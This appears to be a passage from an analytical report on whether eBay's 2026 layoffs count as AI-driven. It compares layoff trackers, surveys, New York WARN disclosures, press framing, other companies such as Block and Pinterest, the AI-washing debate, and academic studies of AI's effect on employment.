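Duarte (2025) keeps a running tracker, *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, on Programs.com, a site that promotes online degrees, including degrees in AI. He includes layoffs when company disclosures, earnings calls or major media reports directly name AI or automation as a driver. By 2 October 2026, he had counted more than 170,000 affected employees for the year.

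Challenger's figure for January to September works out to about 120,000, so Duarte's was at least 40% higher. Duarte's may be higher partly because it includes automation that isn't AI and layoffs outside the United States. It also uses media reports, so a reporter's interpretation can put a company on the list even if the company's own statement would not.

The list was last updated before eBay's October cut, so it cannot include that cut. Neither of eBay's 2026 announcements should qualify under Duarte's stated rule, based on what the company said.

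Other tallies mix several kinds of evidence. The Indian broadcaster NDTV Profit counted more than 5,000 technology layoffs in October by adding up announced plans, reported figures and tracker entries. EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026) notes that the companies cited strategic changes, and that data on AI layoffs count layoffs attributed to AI, not confirmed cases of AI replacing workers. Trackers can also be wrong about whether people were laid off at all. Some counted 198 eBay employees in San Francisco as dismissed, although they were relocated.

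Surveys of managers give even higher numbers. In November, ResumeTemplates.com had the polling company Pollfish survey 1,000 managers at American firms with more than 100 employees. According to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026), 56% thought layoffs in the first half of 2027 were definite or probable. Managers linked planned cuts to weaker sales or a downturn in 43% of cases and to AI or automation in 41%.

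The AI figure is about twice Challenger's share for the year, but the managers could choose several reasons. Most actual job cuts probably have more than one reason, and a count that allows only one omits the rest. Allowing several avoids this problem but doesn't show which reason mattered most. The poll also covers layoffs that managers expect, some of which may never happen.

### New York's question about automation

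Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its WARN form whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job losses. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots.

These forms have an advantage over press reports because the employer answers a standard question in an official document. But reporters who checked the forms during the first year found no employer that had answered yes, even though companies elsewhere were publicly attributing thousands of job cuts to AI.

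That result is hard to interpret. AI may have caused few of the layoffs in New York, or employers may have reasoned that the immediate cause was a reorganisation, even if AI had made it possible. Answering yes brings a company no benefit and may bring unwelcome attention. The form also covers only layoffs large enough to require a notice, so it misses companies that shrink their staff by not replacing people who leave.

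A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would fill part of that gap. It would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor each quarter the layoffs AI caused and the positions they left unfilled because of it, though each company would still have to decide which ones to attribute to AI.

None of this helps with eBay's February round. Its known notices were Californian, and California did not require an answer to such a question.

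### How the press and databases labelled eBay

Most headlines about the October cut contrasted it with eBay's good results. Tech Times UK's *eBay Axes 1,000 Jobs in 9% Staff Cull Despite Surging Stock* (2026) is typical. The table compares some of the coverage with eBay's own statements, using only headlines and summaries for the October articles.

| Source | Round | Main framing | Role given to AI |
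| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eBay's statement | February | Reinvestment and strategic priorities | None |
| Bloomberg | February | The size of the cut | None in the headline |
| Morton | February | Jobs moving overseas | A possible reason for some cuts |
| People Matters | February | Job cuts beside rising AI spending | Context |
| Eurofound | February | Internal restructuring | An example of eBay's priorities |
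| eBay's memo | October | Choices about where to invest | None in the published sentences |
| Betz | October | Streamlining and areas of growth | None |
| Tech Times UK | October | A rising share price and luxury resale | None |
| Morton | October | Simpler operations despite growth | None |

Descriptions of the February cut mentioned AI more than these October headlines did, possibly because of timing. The payments company Block announced a much larger layoff on the same day as eBay's February cut and openly linked it to AI, so reporters had that explanation at hand. In October, few layoffs were attributed to AI.

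Eurofound's entry shows how people can attribute layoffs to AI even when the employer has not. Someone compiling a list of AI layoffs could add eBay after finding "eBay", "800 jobs" and "artificial intelligence" in the EU agency's database, even though eBay's statement did not mention AI and Eurofound filed the case as internal restructuring.

A reader could also make the reverse mistake and conclude from the two layoff announcements alone that AI had nothing to do with eBay's plans. In April, however, Alford had named AI among the company's investments. Whether the cuts count as AI layoffs therefore depends partly on how many of the company's statements a reader considers.

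### Companies that named AI

CFi.CN lists Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that attributed large layoffs to AI in 2026. Block is the clearest contrast with eBay. On 26 February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told staff he was cutting more than 4,000 jobs, reducing the company from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He said the business was strong, and that AI tools combined with smaller, flatter teams had changed how a company could be run.

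Block and eBay were both growing, and both said so. Dorsey argued that Block needed fewer people because of AI, which is a claim that AI can replace workers, while eBay said it wanted to put its money elsewhere.

Dorsey's statement makes Block's layoffs AI-attributed by any of these counts, but it doesn't prove that AI caused all the cuts. Block had roughly tripled its staff between 2019 and 2022, and critics argued that it was correcting earlier over-hiring. His mention of flatter teams also suggests that Block was removing managers, which companies did long before generative AI.

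Pinterest, the image-sharing site, is closer to eBay. In January 2026 it said in a regulatory filing that it would cut just under 15% of its staff. It said it was moving resources to AI-focused roles and teams and prioritizing AI products. This is reallocation, so Pinterest did not need to claim that AI could do the departing employees' work.

eBay may have been doing something similar on a smaller scale, since AI was one of several things it was investing in. The difference in labelling comes largely from the wording. Pinterest named AI in the document that announced its layoffs, whereas eBay spoke of priorities there and named AI on other occasions. A count based on announcements will include Pinterest and leave out eBay.

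Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a stricter test for attributing layoffs to AI. Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast say an employer's plan must name the work AI changes. Procter & Gamble comes fairly close to meeting this test, because it identified which part of the company would shrink and by how much. Dorsey's claim was far broader, and eBay has not said what work, if any, AI took over.

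### The dispute over AI washing

AI washing here means presenting job cuts made for other reasons as a result of AI. (The phrase also refers to companies exaggerating the AI in their products.) Chief executives have an incentive to do this because blaming AI makes a layoff look like foresight, while blaming weak demand or over-hiring means admitting that the business has a problem or that they made a mistake.

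In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics said it suspected that some companies were attributing layoffs to AI to present them as good news for investors. It also reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and it saw little sign of this. But AI could be replacing workers at a few hundred companies and still barely affect national productivity figures, which weakens the second argument.

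Investors seemed to like Dorsey's announcement, and Block's shares rose sharply. But investors also tend to welcome job cuts unrelated to AI. eBay's shares rose about 4.4% after its January 2024 layoffs, which the company attributed to excess staff. To show that the AI label itself raises share prices, one would have to compare similar cuts with and without the label.

Challenger's figures offer a rough check on whether companies are relabelling ordinary layoffs as AI-related. AI-attributed cuts rose from 54,694 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 142,393 in the same period of 2026, while total announced cuts fell 41%. Much of that fall came from the government, which had made very large cuts in 2025. Excluding government jobs, the total still fell by between a fifth and a quarter.

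AI became a much more common explanation for layoffs while companies were announcing fewer of them. Some companies may have changed the reason they gave, or AI may have replaced more people while other causes of layoffs faded. The totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The rise in AI's share of layoffs overstates the growth in AI-attributed cuts, because total cuts fell. The share rose more than fourfold, from about 5% to 21%, while the number of AI-attributed cuts rose by a factor of only 2.6. Had total cuts stayed at their 2025 level, the 2026 share would have been 12%.

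Employers also have reasons to play down AI's role in layoffs. Staff who believe they are training their replacements may resist using AI tools or quit, and politicians and customers may object. A company that says AI can do a job looks foolish if it later has to hire someone to do it.

Amazon's layoffs in October 2025 show how unclear attribution can be. When the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, its message to staff described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the cuts were about culture and were not driven by AI, at least not yet. Whether the cuts count as AI layoffs depends on which statement one accepts, and their number is equal to 45% of Challenger's total for AI-attributed cuts that month.

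eBay's 2026 announcements didn't blame AI for the job cuts, so they don't fit the charge of AI washing, which means exaggerating AI's role in layoffs. If eBay misrepresented AI's role, it understated it. However, reporters and people who compile lists of layoffs can attribute a layoff to AI for much the same reason a company might, which is that it makes an ordinary restructuring sound like part of something larger.

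### What studies of employment have found

Economists can avoid relying on companies' stated reasons for layoffs by looking at who has a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared occupations by how much of their work AI could do, using payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States.

"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a 2025 paper, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison adjusts for shocks that hit a whole company, such as a fall in its sales, so a bad year at a few technology firms can't easily explain the result.

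The main objection is that the decline began just after interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. Both could have hurt young programmers in particular, even within a company that was otherwise doing well. AI tools were also much less capable in early 2023 than they later became, which makes such an early effect somewhat surprising.

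*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares companies that adopted AI with those that did not, using CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the business. From early 2023, the number of junior employees at adopters fell relative to other firms, while the number of senior employees kept rising.

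The fall came mainly from slower hiring rather than more people leaving. A company can use AI to employ fewer people without laying anyone off, and counts of AI layoffs based on WARN notices or trackers would miss this. The study's weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI, so those that advertise for AI specialists may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how many juniors they hire.

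A third approach is to ask companies directly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

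At a company with 12,300 employees, 0.7% would be about 86 jobs, far fewer than the roughly 1,800 that eBay cut in eight months. But an average across all kinds of firms is weak evidence about a technology company, and CFi.CN notes that job cuts after adopting AI are relatively more common at large companies. Executives may also misjudge how AI has affected their staffing, and they answered before more capable tools arrived later in 2026.

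The studies disagree less than they appear to, because AI could have a marked effect on young people in a few occupations and still have a very small one on total employment. If AI had affected eBay's workforce as the first two studies describe, the company would probably have hired fewer junior engineers and support staff. Its growing headcount in 2025 and the high severance cost per job in October don't fit that pattern well.
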